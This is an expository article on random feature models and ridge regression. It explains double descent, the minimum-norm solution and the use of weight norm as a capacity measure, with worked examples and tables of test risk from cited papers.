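# Random feature models and the size of their weights: a reference curve for judging capacity measures in neural networks

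## The model, the norm of its weights, and the question

A random feature model is a neural network with two layers of weights. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. This turns training into a linear algebra problem with an exact solution, so mathematicians can calculate the size of both the model's errors on new data and its trained weights. The model has therefore become a reference point in a wider debate about which property of a neural network indicates how well it will predict data from outside its training set. The traditional answer is the number of weights, and a rival answer is their size.

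### Regression, test error and overfitting

Regression is the task of predicting a number from some inputs. In supervised regression, a program learns from examples that come with the correct answer, or label. In *CS229 Lecture Notes*, written for a Stanford machine learning course, Ng and Ma (2023) fit a straight line to the floor areas and prices of 47 houses in Portland, Oregon. The line predicts a price, in thousands of dollars, of 71.27 plus 0.1345 times the area in square feet. For a house of 2,104 square feet, this gives about $354,000, while the actual price was $400,000. No other straight line has a smaller sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual prices of the 47 houses.

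The training error is the average squared gap on the training examples. The test error, which is what matters in practice, is the expected squared gap on a new example from the same source. Some of the test error is unavoidable, because two houses with the same floor area can sell at different prices. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, subtract the smallest error that any predictor could achieve and study the remainder, called the test risk, R.

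A low training error does not guarantee a low test risk. Suppose the true relationship is a gentle curve and the labels contain some noise. A straight line will miss the curve no matter how many examples there are. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are examples will overfit, passing through every training point, noise included, and swinging wildly in between.

The bias-variance decomposition makes this precise. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source, fitting the same kind of model to each, and averaging the predictions. Bias is the gap between that average prediction and the truth. Variance is the amount by which the individual fits scatter around their average. At any given input,

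expected test error = noise + bias² + variance.

The straight line has high bias and low variance, and the polynomial has the reverse. Textbooks usually add the empirical generalisation that bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complicated, so that test error traces a U. The decomposition itself is an identity and does not depend on the shape of the curve, so, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, it still holds under double descent, in which test error peaks and then falls a second time as a model grows.

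### Random features

A random feature model predicts with the formula

f(x) = p^(-1/2) Σ a_j φ(x, w_j), with the sum running over j = 1, …, p.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each w_j is a list of random weights, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function that combines x and w_j into a single number, a feature of the input. A common choice is to multiply the entries of x by those of w_j, add up the products, and apply the ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The prediction is a weighted sum of p features, with output weights a_j, where p is the width of the network's hidden layer. It is nonlinear in x but linear in the a_j, and training changes only the a_j.

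Random feature models began as a way to save computing time. Kernel methods, among the leading machine learning tools of the 2000s, predict by comparing a new input with the training examples through a similarity function called a kernel. Training them involves a table of similarities between all pairs of examples, which becomes very slow to compute for large datasets. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht showed how to approximate many kernels by drawing random features, multiplying the feature lists of two inputs entry by entry, and adding up the products. Their best-known recipe projects the input onto a random direction and takes the cosine and sine of the result. Each random direction gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the kernel, and averaging over many of them reduces the noise. The factor p^(-1/2) comes from this averaging. It appears in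 both feature lists, so multiplying them gives the factor 1/p needed for a mean.

On a dataset of 522,000 examples of forest cover, an exact kernel method took 44 hours to reach an error of 2.2%, while ridge regression on one kind of random feature reached the same error in 25 minutes. The cosine features had an error of 11.6% on that dataset, so the choice of φ matters. Rahimi and Recht were not trying to develop a theory of neural networks, but later researchers took up their method because it is also a neural network with a frozen first layer.

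### Ridge regression and the minimum-norm solution

To fit the output weights, put the features of the n training examples into a table Z with n rows and p columns. The entry in row i and column j is p^(-1/2) φ(x_i, w_j). Let y be the list of n labels. Ridge regression chooses the list of weights a that minimises

Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a number, zero or larger, that sets the price of large weights. The solution is

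a = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy.

Here Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped. The list Zᵀy has one entry per feature, measuring how closely that feature lines up with the labels. The p-by-p table ZᵀZ measures how much the features overlap on the training data. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, which corrects for the overlap so that two similar features do not both get full credit.

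With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, which breaks down when p exceeds n because, as Ng and Ma note, the table has no inverse if there are fewer independent examples than features. Many different lists of weights then fit the training data equally well. Any positive λ makes the solution unique. As λ shrinks towards zero, the ridge solution approaches the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest ‖a‖² among all the weights that fit the data best. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, add that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most neural network training, ends at the same place on this problem if it starts from zero weights or close to them. Every step then adds some combination of the rows of Z, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit that such combinations can build.

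### A fit by hand

Suppose there are two training examples, an input of 1 with label 2 and an input of 2 with label 1. The features are ReLUs with a slope and an offset, and the random draw gives A = max(x, 0).

With A as the only feature, p = 1 and the model is f(x) = aA. Feature A equals 1 at the first input and 2 at the second, so ZᵀZ = 1² + 2² = 5 and Zᵀy = 1·2 + 2·1 = 4. Ridge regression gives a = 4/(5 + λ), which is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.5 when λ = 3. No value of a can fit both labels, and the unpenalised model predicts 0.8 and 1.6 where the labels are 2 and 1.

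Now add B = max(2 − x, 0) and C = max(x − 1, 0). At the input 1 the three features equal 1, 1 and 0, and at the input 2 they equal 2, 0 and 1. Write c for each weight divided by √3, which absorbs the factor p^(-1/2). An exact fit requires

c_A + c_B = 2 and 2c_A + c_C = 1.

Two equations cannot pin down three unknowns. Any value of c_A will do, and the other two coefficients follow from it. Three of the infinitely many exact fits are:

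| c_A | c_B | c_C | Prediction at x = 3 | ‖a‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 7 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 39 |

All three have a training error of zero, but their predictions at the input 3 differ. The squared norm is 18c_A² − 24c_A + 15, which is smallest at c_A = 2/3, so the top row is the minimum-norm solution. Ridge regression with λ = 0.01 comes close to it, with a squared norm of 6.67. With λ = 1 the squared norm drops to 1.05, but the predictions at the two training inputs fall to 0.83 and 0.92, where the targets are 2 and 1.

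With exactly two features, the model would have only one exact fit. Its squared norm would be 5 with features A and B, 10 with B and C, and 26 with A and C. The case p = n is the interpolation threshold, where the model first becomes able to fit the data exactly. Weight norms tend to peak there because the only exact fit can require large weights.

The example also shows that the norm of the weights depends on the labels and on the particular fit, whereas the number of weights is set before the model is fitted to any data. If we swap the two labels, so that the data lie on the line y = x, the smallest squared norm falls from 7 to 2.5, although the inputs, the features and the number of weights are unchanged.

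### Which norm

Since the labels contain noise, the fitted weights are partly random. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, therefore use the expected value of ‖a‖² over the noise, with the inputs and random features held fixed, as the weight norm N. Like the test risk, N splits into a part that comes from the true relationship and a part that comes from noise. Noise of variance σ² adds σ²/5 to N in the one-feature example and 3.5σ² in the three-feature example, because the larger model also reproduces the noise, which requires larger weights.

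N is a squared length, whereas many papers plot the length itself. N also depends on the factor p^(-1/2) in the model. If the three-feature model gets a second copy of each feature, the width doubles to 6, but the minimum-norm fit is the same function and ‖a‖² is still 7. Without the factor, the squared norm would fall from 7/3 to 7/6.

The choice of convention can make a large difference in published results. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) fits ten data points with 40 random ReLU features and then with 4,000. Its model has no p^(-1/2) factor, but for this comparison the paper multiplies the norms by the square root of the width, which amounts to the same convention. The reported norms are about 695 and 159, a ratio of 4.4, or 19 after squaring. Without the rescaling, the ratio would be 44, or 1,900 after squaring.

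The convention also affects a popular explanation of why the smallest norm falls as models widen. Hastie and colleagues reason that, with more columns in the feature table, the fit can spread its weight over more of them, which lowers the norm. This always holds for weights without the factor, but with the factor a useless feature can raise the norm. In the example, a fourth feature equal to zero at both training inputs would raise ‖a‖² from 7 to 9.3. Any fall in N with width is therefore a result about typical random features and has to be derived.

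The scaling of the penalty λ also varies between papers. Misiakiewicz and Montanari divide the sum of squared errors by n before adding the penalty, so λ in the ridge formula above corresponds to λ/n in theirs.

### Capacity, and the question

A capacity measure is a number meant to indicate how complicated a function a model can fit, or has fitted. Its main use is to warn of overfitting. People want to use it to predict which of two networks is more likely to fail on new data, and theorists need it to prove limits on how far test error can exceed training error.

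For a long time the number of parameters looked like an adequate measure of capacity. In classical statistics the examples far outnumber the parameters, and adding parameters eventually makes predictions worse. Belkin and colleagues, who equate capacity with parameter count, cite a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly. But practitioners routinely train very large networks to zero or near-zero training error and get accurate predictions.

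As Hastie and colleagues recount, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that leading network architectures could fit the training data exactly even when the labels were random. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so a network that has memorised them can only guess on new examples. The same architecture does well on new examples when trained on the true labels. The parameter count is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

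The norm can at least change when the labels change, as the two-point example shows. The theoretical case for it goes back to Peter Bartlett's 1998 argument that the size of a network's weights matters more than the size of the network. Belkin and colleagues' intuition is that a smaller norm corresponds to a smoother function, and that the smoothest function that fits the observations is the simplest explanation of them. This intuition holds only for problems where the true function is smooth.

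An obvious worry is that one can change the horizontal axis until the curve looks right. In the 2025 talk *Be aware of model capacity when talking about generalization in machine learning*, Liu quotes Recht, the co-inventor of random features, as saying that freedom to define capacity lets him "see whatever curve I want to see". I think the worry is fair for any plot whose axis was picked after the results came in.

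 It has less force against a curve that a formula fixes in advance, because trained networks can then fail to match it.

Wang and colleagues supply such a formula for random feature models in *The φ Curve* (NeurIPS 2025). They hold n and λ fixed, vary the width p, and plot R against N, with one point for each width. They ask what the test-error curve looks like when weight norm replaces width on the horizontal axis, without claiming that the norm is the best measure of capacity. A further question is whether networks that train all their weights trace a similar curve.

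The random feature model suits this purpose because it is about the simplest nonlinear network for which both coordinates of the plot can be calculated. The ridge formula gives the weights exactly. Random matrix theory, the study of large tables of random numbers, then supplies deterministic equivalents, which are formulas without randomness that closely approximate R and N when n and p are large. The approximation is good even at modest sizes. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with only 100 training examples, the measured points cluster around the calculated curves.

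Random feature models are also mathematically linked to ordinary networks. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe conditions under which the weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so that a model linear in its weights approximates the network well. For a two-layer network, the part of this linear model that covers changes in the output weights is exactly a random feature model, and a second part covers changes in the first-layer weights. In practice, training often changes the first-layer weights a great deal, and the calculated curve is not guaranteed to hold for such networks.

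## Linear regression with equal-strength features: a curve that can be worked by hand

The curve of test risk against weight norm is easiest to calculate for ordinary linear regression, which has no random first layer. The features are then the inputs themselves, so the number of weights p equals the input dimension d, and the factor p^(-1/2) drops out. Suppose that each input x consists of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the label is

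y = β_1 x_1 + … + β_d x_d + noise.

Here β is a fixed list of true weights whose squares add up to b, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The features have equal strength (they are isotropic), meaning that the inputs vary by the same amount in every direction.

When the features have equal strength, the test risk R is the squared distance from the fitted weights to the true weights. The prediction error on a new input x is the sum of the errors in the fitted weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of x, and the expected square of that sum is the sum of the squared weight errors. N is the squared distance from the fitted weights to zero.

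### The formulas for R and N

With more examples than features (d < n), least squares has a single solution, which equals β plus an error caused by the label noise. The error averages to zero over the noise, so its expected squared length simply adds to that of β:

R = σ²d/(n − d) and N = b + R.

With more features than examples (d > n), the minimum-norm solution is a combination of the n training inputs, so it lies in an n-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space of weights. The fit recovers the part of β inside this subspace and leaves out the rest. To find how much it leaves out, Hastie and colleagues use a symmetry argument. Normally distributed inputs favour no direction, so the expected share of β's squared length inside the subspace is the same whichever way β points. Averaged over d perpendicular directions, an n-dimensional subspace captures a share of n/d. The noise adds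 an error inside the subspace, and the result is

R = b(1 − n/d) + σ²n/(d − n) and N = bn/d + σ²n/(d − n).

The noise term is the same in both formulas. The missing signal, b(1 − n/d), raises R and lowers N by the same amount. The previous section defined bias by averaging over training inputs as well as noise, so only b(1 − n/d)² of the missing signal is bias. The rest is variance, because the subspace changes from one training set to the next.

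Hastie and colleagues proved the formulas as limits, with n and d growing in a fixed ratio. Their proof requires the inputs to have independent entries with mean 0, variance 1 and not too many extreme values, but the entries need not be normally distributed. The limits are also accurate at ordinary sizes. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) found close agreement with the formulas for R in simulations with 1,000 features.

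### Why both quantities blow up at n = d

The training inputs form a data matrix X with one example per row. X has a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value s that measures how far the inputs spread along it. Least squares estimates the weight along each direction by dividing the matching component of the labels by s. This also divides the label noise by s, so noise of variance σ² adds σ²/s² to the expected squared error of that weight. If s = 0, the inputs have no component along that direction, so the minimum-norm solution gives it zero weight and noise adds no error. The error from noise is therefore largest where s is small but not zero.

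Nakkiran explains how such directions arise by adding one example at a time. Let T be the expected sum of 1/s² over the non-zero singular values, so that the noise term is σ²T. Suppose there are n examples so far, with n < d. Most of a new input usually lies in the subspace that the earlier inputs already span, and the part outside it has a squared length of about d − n. By Nakkiran's estimate, the new example raises T by about (1 + T)/(d − n). Each step therefore multiplies 1 + T by (d − n + 1)/(d − n). Starting from T = 0 and multiplying the steps together, almost everything cancels, which leaves

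T = n/(d − n + 1).

For large d, this is approximately the n/(d − n) in the formulas. For n > d, swapping the roles of rows and columns gives d/(n − d).

Most of the growth in the weights from label noise comes from the last few examples added before the threshold. With 500 features and 499 examples, the inputs span all but one direction. The 500th input has a length of about 22, but its component in that direction is typically around 1. The weight along that direction is determined by this small component, so label noise dominates the estimate.

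For normally distributed inputs, the expected noise term also has an exact form. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, gives it as σ²n/(d − 1 − n) when n < d − 1 and σ²d/(n − 1 − d) when n > d + 1. When n and d differ by at most one, the expectation is infinite. Any single training set still gives a finite error, but a few rare ones give errors so large that the average diverges.

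Holzmüller also proved that better features cannot remove the peak. For almost any distribution of p ≥ n features, the noise adds at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n) to the expected test risk, which is n times the noise variance at p = n. The proof requires that the feature table almost never contains redundant rows or columns. Random networks with smooth activations such as tanh meet this condition, but ReLU networks can violate it because a ReLU feature is exactly linear wherever its input is positive.

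The peak also appears in real data. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, ran unpenalised linear regression on tables of life expectancy, Californian house prices and diabetes patients, varying the number of training examples. In all three, test error spiked at n = d, where the smallest non-zero singular value of the training inputs was also at its lowest. In their analysis, a direction contributes to the spike only if its singular value is small, the labels contain error that lines up with it, and the test inputs vary along it. The spike disappeared when they removed any one of these conditions. The error in the labels need not be random, since a pattern that no linear model can capture has the same effect.

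### The line and the hyperbola

For d < n, the relationship between risk and norm is already a straight line, R = N − b. For d > n, we can eliminate n with a substitution. Write u = b(1 − n/d) for the missing signal and v = σ²/(1 − n/d). The noise term equals v − σ², so

R + σ² = v + u and N − b + σ² = v − u.

The difference between the squares of v + u and v − u is 4uv, and the product uv is bσ², in which n no longer appears. This gives the hyperbola that Wang and colleagues derived:

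(R + σ²)² − (N − b + σ²)² = 4bσ².

The table uses the values from their plot of this curve: d = 500, b = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Examples n | Missing signal | Noise term | Norm N | Risk R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| 250 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 342 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 | 10.0 |
| 600 | 0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

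With no data, the fitted weights are all zero, so N = 0 and R = 10. As n grows, the norm rises and the risk falls to a local minimum at N = b − σ² = 9, which takes about 342 examples. Both then increase towards infinity as n approaches 500. Beyond n = 500, both fall along the straight line towards N = 10 and R = 0, where the fitted weights equal the true ones.

More data increases the risk on part of this path. A model with 450 examples has nearly twice the risk of one with 342. Between 450 and 550 examples, the fit is worse than always predicting zero, which has a risk of 10. The dip in risk at 342 exists only because the signal is stronger than the noise. Hastie and colleagues show that if b is no larger than σ², the minimum-norm fit with n < d is always worse than predicting zero.

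The norm in the table changes because the number of examples n changes, while the number of weights d stays at 500. In the random-feature curve, n is fixed and the width varies. We could vary d in the linear model instead, and the points would fall on the same line and hyperbola because the formulas depend only on the ratio n/d. But each new feature would add its own true weight, so the problem would change with d, whereas it stays the same when only n varies.

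A small norm can mean that the model has learned very little. This is the case at n = 50, where the norm is 1.1, the smallest in the table, and the risk is 9.1. The norm grows mostly because the fit recovers more signal up to the turning point, and mostly because of noise after it.

For norms above b, the curve has two branches, so the norm alone does not determine the risk. The formulas for d > n can be rearranged to

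R = N − b + 2b(1 − n/d).

At equal norm, the over-parameterised fit therefore has a higher risk than the under-parameterised one, by twice the missing signal. For example, the norm is 15 with either 600 or 432 examples, but the risk is 5 with 600 and 7.7 with 432. The model with 432 examples has lost some of the true signal, which shortens its weights, so it must contain more noise to reach the same norm. As n approaches d, the missing signal shrinks to zero and the two branches converge. In random feature models, the over-parameterised fit has the lower risk at equal norm.

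The line stays straight when the features differ in strength, but its slope changes. Wang and colleagues show that for d < n the risk is then (N − b) × d/S, where S is the sum of 1/strength over all features and a feature's strength is its variance. (If the features are correlated, the strengths are the variances along the perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary independently.) Suppose half of the 500 features have variance 1 and half have variance 0.1. Then S is 2,750, so the slope is 0.18 instead of 1. The slope is lower because an error in the weight of a weak feature hardly affects predictions but counts in full towards the norm. For d > n with unequal strengths, there is no comparably simple formula.

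### Adding a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty replaces the 1/s² in the noise term with s²/(s² + λ)², which goes to zero as s does. The tiny singular values near the threshold can then no longer blow up the weights. For equal-strength features, Wang and colleagues eliminated n for any fixed λ and obtained a cubic equation linking R, N and λ. At one value of λ it collapses to a straight line:

R = b − N when λ = dσ²/b.

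In the example this value is 50. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that it is also the penalty with the lowest expected risk, and that it is the same for every n. The next table gives the predictions of Wang and colleagues' formulas for λ = 50.

| Examples n | R, no penalty | R, λ = 50 | N, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
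| 250 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 342 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 500 | unbounded | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 600 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |

The risk now falls at every step, and the norm rises towards 10 without overshooting. The penalty has a very large effect close to the threshold and little effect far from it.

Bayesian statistics explains why this particular λ produces a straight line. Suppose we treat the unknown entries of β as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance b/d, so that their squares add up to b on average. Our best guess at β after seeing the data is its posterior mean, the average of its possible values weighted by how plausible the data make them. For this model, the posterior mean is the ridge solution with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is dσ²/b.

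The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any guess, so its error must be uncorrelated with the guess. Otherwise we could improve the guess by rescaling it. The fitted weights and their error are therefore perpendicular on average, and they add up to β, so b = N + R by Pythagoras' theorem. In the regression problem β is fixed rather than random, but with equal-strength features R and N depend only on its squared length, so the result still holds exactly at any n and d.

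For other penalties, we can work out the same sum from the singular values:

N + R − b = 2(σ² − λb/d) × the expected sum of s²/(s² + λ)².

The last factor is always positive, so the sign depends only on λ. Fits with too small a penalty lie above the line R = b − N, and fits with too large a penalty lie below it. With a very large penalty, the curve approaches R = (√b − √N)², and the fitted weights point in the right direction but are too short.

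Lying below the line is not an advantage. With λ = 500 and 1,000 examples, the norm is 4.0 and the risk is 2.3. On the line for λ = 50, the risk at a norm of 4.0 is 6.0, but that point uses only about 233 examples. With 1,000 examples, λ = 50 gives a risk of 0.8. Curves for different penalties therefore cannot be ranked by their height in a plot of risk against norm, because points at the same norm can come from very different amounts of data.

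### When the best penalty removes the peak

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that with equal-strength features and the best penalty, adding an example never raises the expected risk. The best penalty is λ = dσ²/b, and the risk then equals the expected sum of σ²/(s² + λ) over all d directions, including those with s = 0. Adding a row to X cannot lower any of its singular values, and every term in the sum shrinks as s grows, so the risk cannot rise. Without a penalty, a singular value that rises from zero to a tiny number replaces a modest loss of signal with a huge noise term, whereas with the best penalty the same change slightly lowers the risk. The proof also works for any larger penalty.

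A second theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues covers model size. They fix the number of examples and compare models that use only a random subspace of the inputs, varying the subspace's dimension. With the best penalty for each size, a larger model is never worse. The best penalty now depends on the size, because any signal outside the subspace acts as extra noise.

Neither theorem extends to every dataset, and Nakkiran and colleagues give a counterexample with two features. In 98% of examples, only the first feature is active and the label is always 1. In the other 2%, only the second is active and the label is 20 or −20 at random. With the best penalty, going from one training example to two raises the expected test error from below 8.157 to above 8.179. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one needs none, but ridge regression applies the same λ to both. The increase is tiny,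 and it depends on the noise being concentrated in one feature.

For normally distributed inputs with unequal strengths and constant noise, they conjecture that more data never hurts under the best penalty. They tested a case with 30 features, half of them ten times as strong as the rest. Without a penalty, the risk peaked at about 15 examples, the number of strong features, and again at 30. With the best penalty, which now varied with n, both peaks disappeared.

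Their experiments with other models gave similar results. They trained random ReLU features to classify images of clothing, and tuned ridge regression removed the peak whether they varied the number of examples or the number of features. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, with a similar penalty on all the weights. With the best penalty for each network size, the error fell almost steadily as size increased, although no single penalty was best for all the networks. No theorem supports this last result, since these networks are not linear in their weights.

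In practice we know neither b nor σ², so we cannot calculate the best λ directly. Hastie and colleagues proved that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a fit to all the others, finds a penalty that performs as well as the best λ in the large-size limit. They also proved that with equal-strength features, tuned ridge regression has a lower risk than the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples. This advantage can disappear when the strengths differ. If β lies mostly along the strongest directions, the best penalty can shrink to zero, which makes the minimum-norm solution the best ridge fit.

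## Random features as the width grows: the peak, the second fall and the effect of ridge

In linear regression on raw inputs, adding a weight means adding an input variable, so changing the model's size also changes the task. With random features, the number of features p can grow from ten to a million while the training examples stay the same. A plot of test error against p is the standard illustration of double descent.

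### The MNIST experiment

Belkin and colleagues drew the best-known version of that plot. They fitted random Fourier features, the cosine and sine features of Rahimi and Recht, to 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel pictures of handwritten digits. The model has ten outputs, one per digit, and training pulls the output for the correct digit towards 1 and the others towards 0. They used no ridge penalty and chose the minimum-norm solution.

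As the width grows, the test error first follows the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a peak at p = 10,000, the number of training images. A model of this width fits the training images exactly but has "no predictive ability" on new ones, which for ten digits means an error rate of about 90%. Past the peak, the error drops quickly and ends up below the bottom of the U. The infinite-width model, an exact kernel method, has a lower test error than every finite-width model in the experiment.

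In the same figure, the norm of the fitted weights also peaks at 10,000 features and then falls. Some of that fall is probably an effect of scaling, because the paper mentions rescaling the norm for width only in its ten-point example. Scaling cannot explain the peak, because it changes the norm smoothly with width.

The peak also came at p = n on small photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), recorded speech (TIMIT) and newsgroup posts. Random ReLU features gave very similar curves on MNIST and SVHN. Belkin and colleagues ran each setting only once because the results hardly varied between runs.

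They also suggest why the peak had received little attention before. Random features save computing time only when p is much smaller than n, so few people had a reason to try p = n. Some statistical analyses recommended a width proportional to √n log n, which is about 920 for 10,000 examples if the constant is 1. Most practitioners also used some form of regularisation, which can hide the peak.

### The second fall depends on which exact fit we choose

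Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall to the minimum-norm rule. The infinite-width kernel method finds the exact fit with the smallest norm of all, and a wider random feature model can approximate that fit more closely.

*Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) tests this with random ReLU features on 3,000 MNIST images. Instead of choosing the exact fit whose weights are closest to zero, it chooses the one whose weights are closest to a random point at distance D from zero. With D = 0, the usual double descent appears. As D grows, performance gets worse and the curve moves towards the classical prediction that larger models overfit.

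This result holds because the exact fit closest to a point q is the minimum-norm fit plus the part of q that doesn't affect the training predictions. For a random q, the squared length of that part averages D²(1 − n/p), which is zero at the threshold and approaches D² in very wide models. On new inputs, that part of q adds predictions unrelated to the target.

The same thing can happen in ordinary training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that gradient descent on a linear model, in the limit of small steps, converges to the weights closest to its starting weights among those that fit the training data exactly. Output weights that start large and random therefore keep most of their initial randomness in a wide model, and extra width no longer guarantees lower test error.

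### An exact curve for high-dimensional inputs

*The generalization error of random features regression* (Mei and Montanari, 2020) derives a formula for the whole curve. The inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions with radius √d, so each input variable has variance 1. The random weights w_j lie on the same sphere, and each feature applies an activation such as the ReLU to w_j·x/√d. The label is a linear function of x whose squared weights add up to b, plus a random nonlinear function with variance c, plus noise with variance σ².

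The formula is exact in the limit where n, p and d all go to infinity while the ratios p/d and n/d stay fixed. A problem with d = 100, n = 300 and p = 600 then belongs to the same family as one with d = 1,000, n = 3,000 and p = 6,000. In larger members of the family, the risk depends less and less on the particular random draw. In the limit it has the form

R = b·B + (σ² + c)·V + c.

B is the share of the linear signal that the fit gets wrong when the labels contain no noise. V is the variance that each unit of noise causes. Both are ratios of polynomials in the product of two unknowns that solve a pair of coupled equations. B and V depend only on p/d, n/d, λ and the shape of the activation.

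The nonlinear variance c appears twice because the model cannot learn any of the nonlinear part. That part adds directly to the risk, and it also disturbs the fit in the same way as label noise. Even a purely quadratic function of 100 variables has about 5,000 coefficients, far too many to estimate from 300 examples. Mei and Montanari tested the comparison with noise on three targets, each with a linear part of size 1. One target added noise of variance 0.5, and the other two each added a different quadratic term of variance 0.5 and no noise. The three error curves nearly coincided.

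### Bias and variance on either side of the threshold

Mei and Montanari also prove that the limiting risk stays the same if we replace each feature with a constant, plus a multiple of w·x/√d, plus fresh random noise. For the ReLU, the linear part has a squared coefficient of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of about 0.091. In the real model, x completely determines the part that the noise replaces, but this part is almost uncorrelated between features, so it acts like noise in the regression.

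Each feature is therefore a noisy reading of the input, and even the best combination of p readings misses some share e of the linear signal. Least squares cannot distinguish the missed part from label noise. Without a penalty, the formulas for p < n reduce to

V = p/(n − p) and B = e·n/(n − p).

V is the noise term from linear regression with p in place of d. B is new, and it also goes to infinity at p = n. The peak therefore appears even when the labels contain no noise, as Mei and Montanari show in a noise-free plot with n/d = 3. They define bias by averaging over label noise only, so the definition at the start would count part of B as variance.

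For p > n, they proved that B and V both strictly decrease as the width grows. In linear regression the bias rises beyond the threshold, but here it falls because the signal stays the same as p grows and extra features average out the noise in the readings.

The table gives the values of the formulas for ReLU features with d = 100, n = 300, b = 1, σ² = 0.5, c = 0 and a vanishing penalty. A predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 1.

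| Width p | B | V | Risk R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 250 | 1.07 | 5.00 | 3.57 |
| 300 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
| 400 | 0.46 | 3.32 | 2.12 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| far wider | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The U reaches its minimum risk of 0.90 at about 75 features. The risk is already below 0.90 at 600 features, and it ends at about a fifth of that value. Strictly, these numbers are for a penalty that shrinks to zero after the dimensions have gone to infinity. Mei and Montanari conjecture, but do not prove, that the minimum-norm solution gives the same values.

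They also derived a formula for the size of the fitted weights. Their model has no p^(-1/2) factor, but they follow p/d times the squared norm, which equals N/d. At d = 100 and n = 300, with a small penalty, N/d rises until p = n, then falls and levels off at a constant as the width goes to infinity. The levelling off shows that N falls past the peak, whatever the scaling. The penalised training error falls steadily throughout.

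Real inputs are not spread evenly over a sphere. *High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (2025) covers inputs whose entries have different variances. Its simulations take the variances from MNIST images reduced to 50 pixels and use the cube function as the activation. Double descent persists when λ is small enough.

The peak can also move away from p = n when each example supplies more than one number to fit. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) trained random ReLU features on the target's value and its slope in one direction. The model must then satisfy more equations to interpolate, so the threshold moves. In their calculations and simulations with d = 100, the slope data helped mainly in under-parameterised models. In very wide models it made predictions of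 the target's value less accurate, even without noise.

### How the ridge penalty changes the curve

Statements about error against width often leave out the ridge penalty, although the shape of the curve depends on it. The next table shows the risk for the same task under four rules for choosing λ. (The penalties in Mei and Montanari's paper have to be multiplied by n/d to match the λ used here. The value 0.003 corresponds to the 0.001 in their simulations.)

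| Width p | λ → 0 | λ = 0.003 | λ = 0.03 | Best λ for each width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.80 (λ = 1.1) |
| 150 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.56 (λ = 0.36) |
| 300 | unbounded | 2.05 | 0.68 | 0.41 (λ = 0.23) |
| 600 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.31 (λ = 0.17) |
| 3,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 (λ = 0.09) |
| far wider | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 (λ = 0.03) |

With a vanishing ridge penalty λ, the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as the width grows. Fixing λ at 0.003 lowers the peak, but a model with 300 features still has twice the error of always predicting zero. At λ = 0.03 the peak is gone. If we tune λ separately for each width, the error falls steadily as the width grows.

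In the plots of Mei and Montanari, which cover several penalties and both strong and weak signals, the error for any fixed λ is lowest at a very large width, so none of these curves is a plain U. When theorists say that exact calculations recover the classical U, they are plotting error against something other than width, such as the weight norm.

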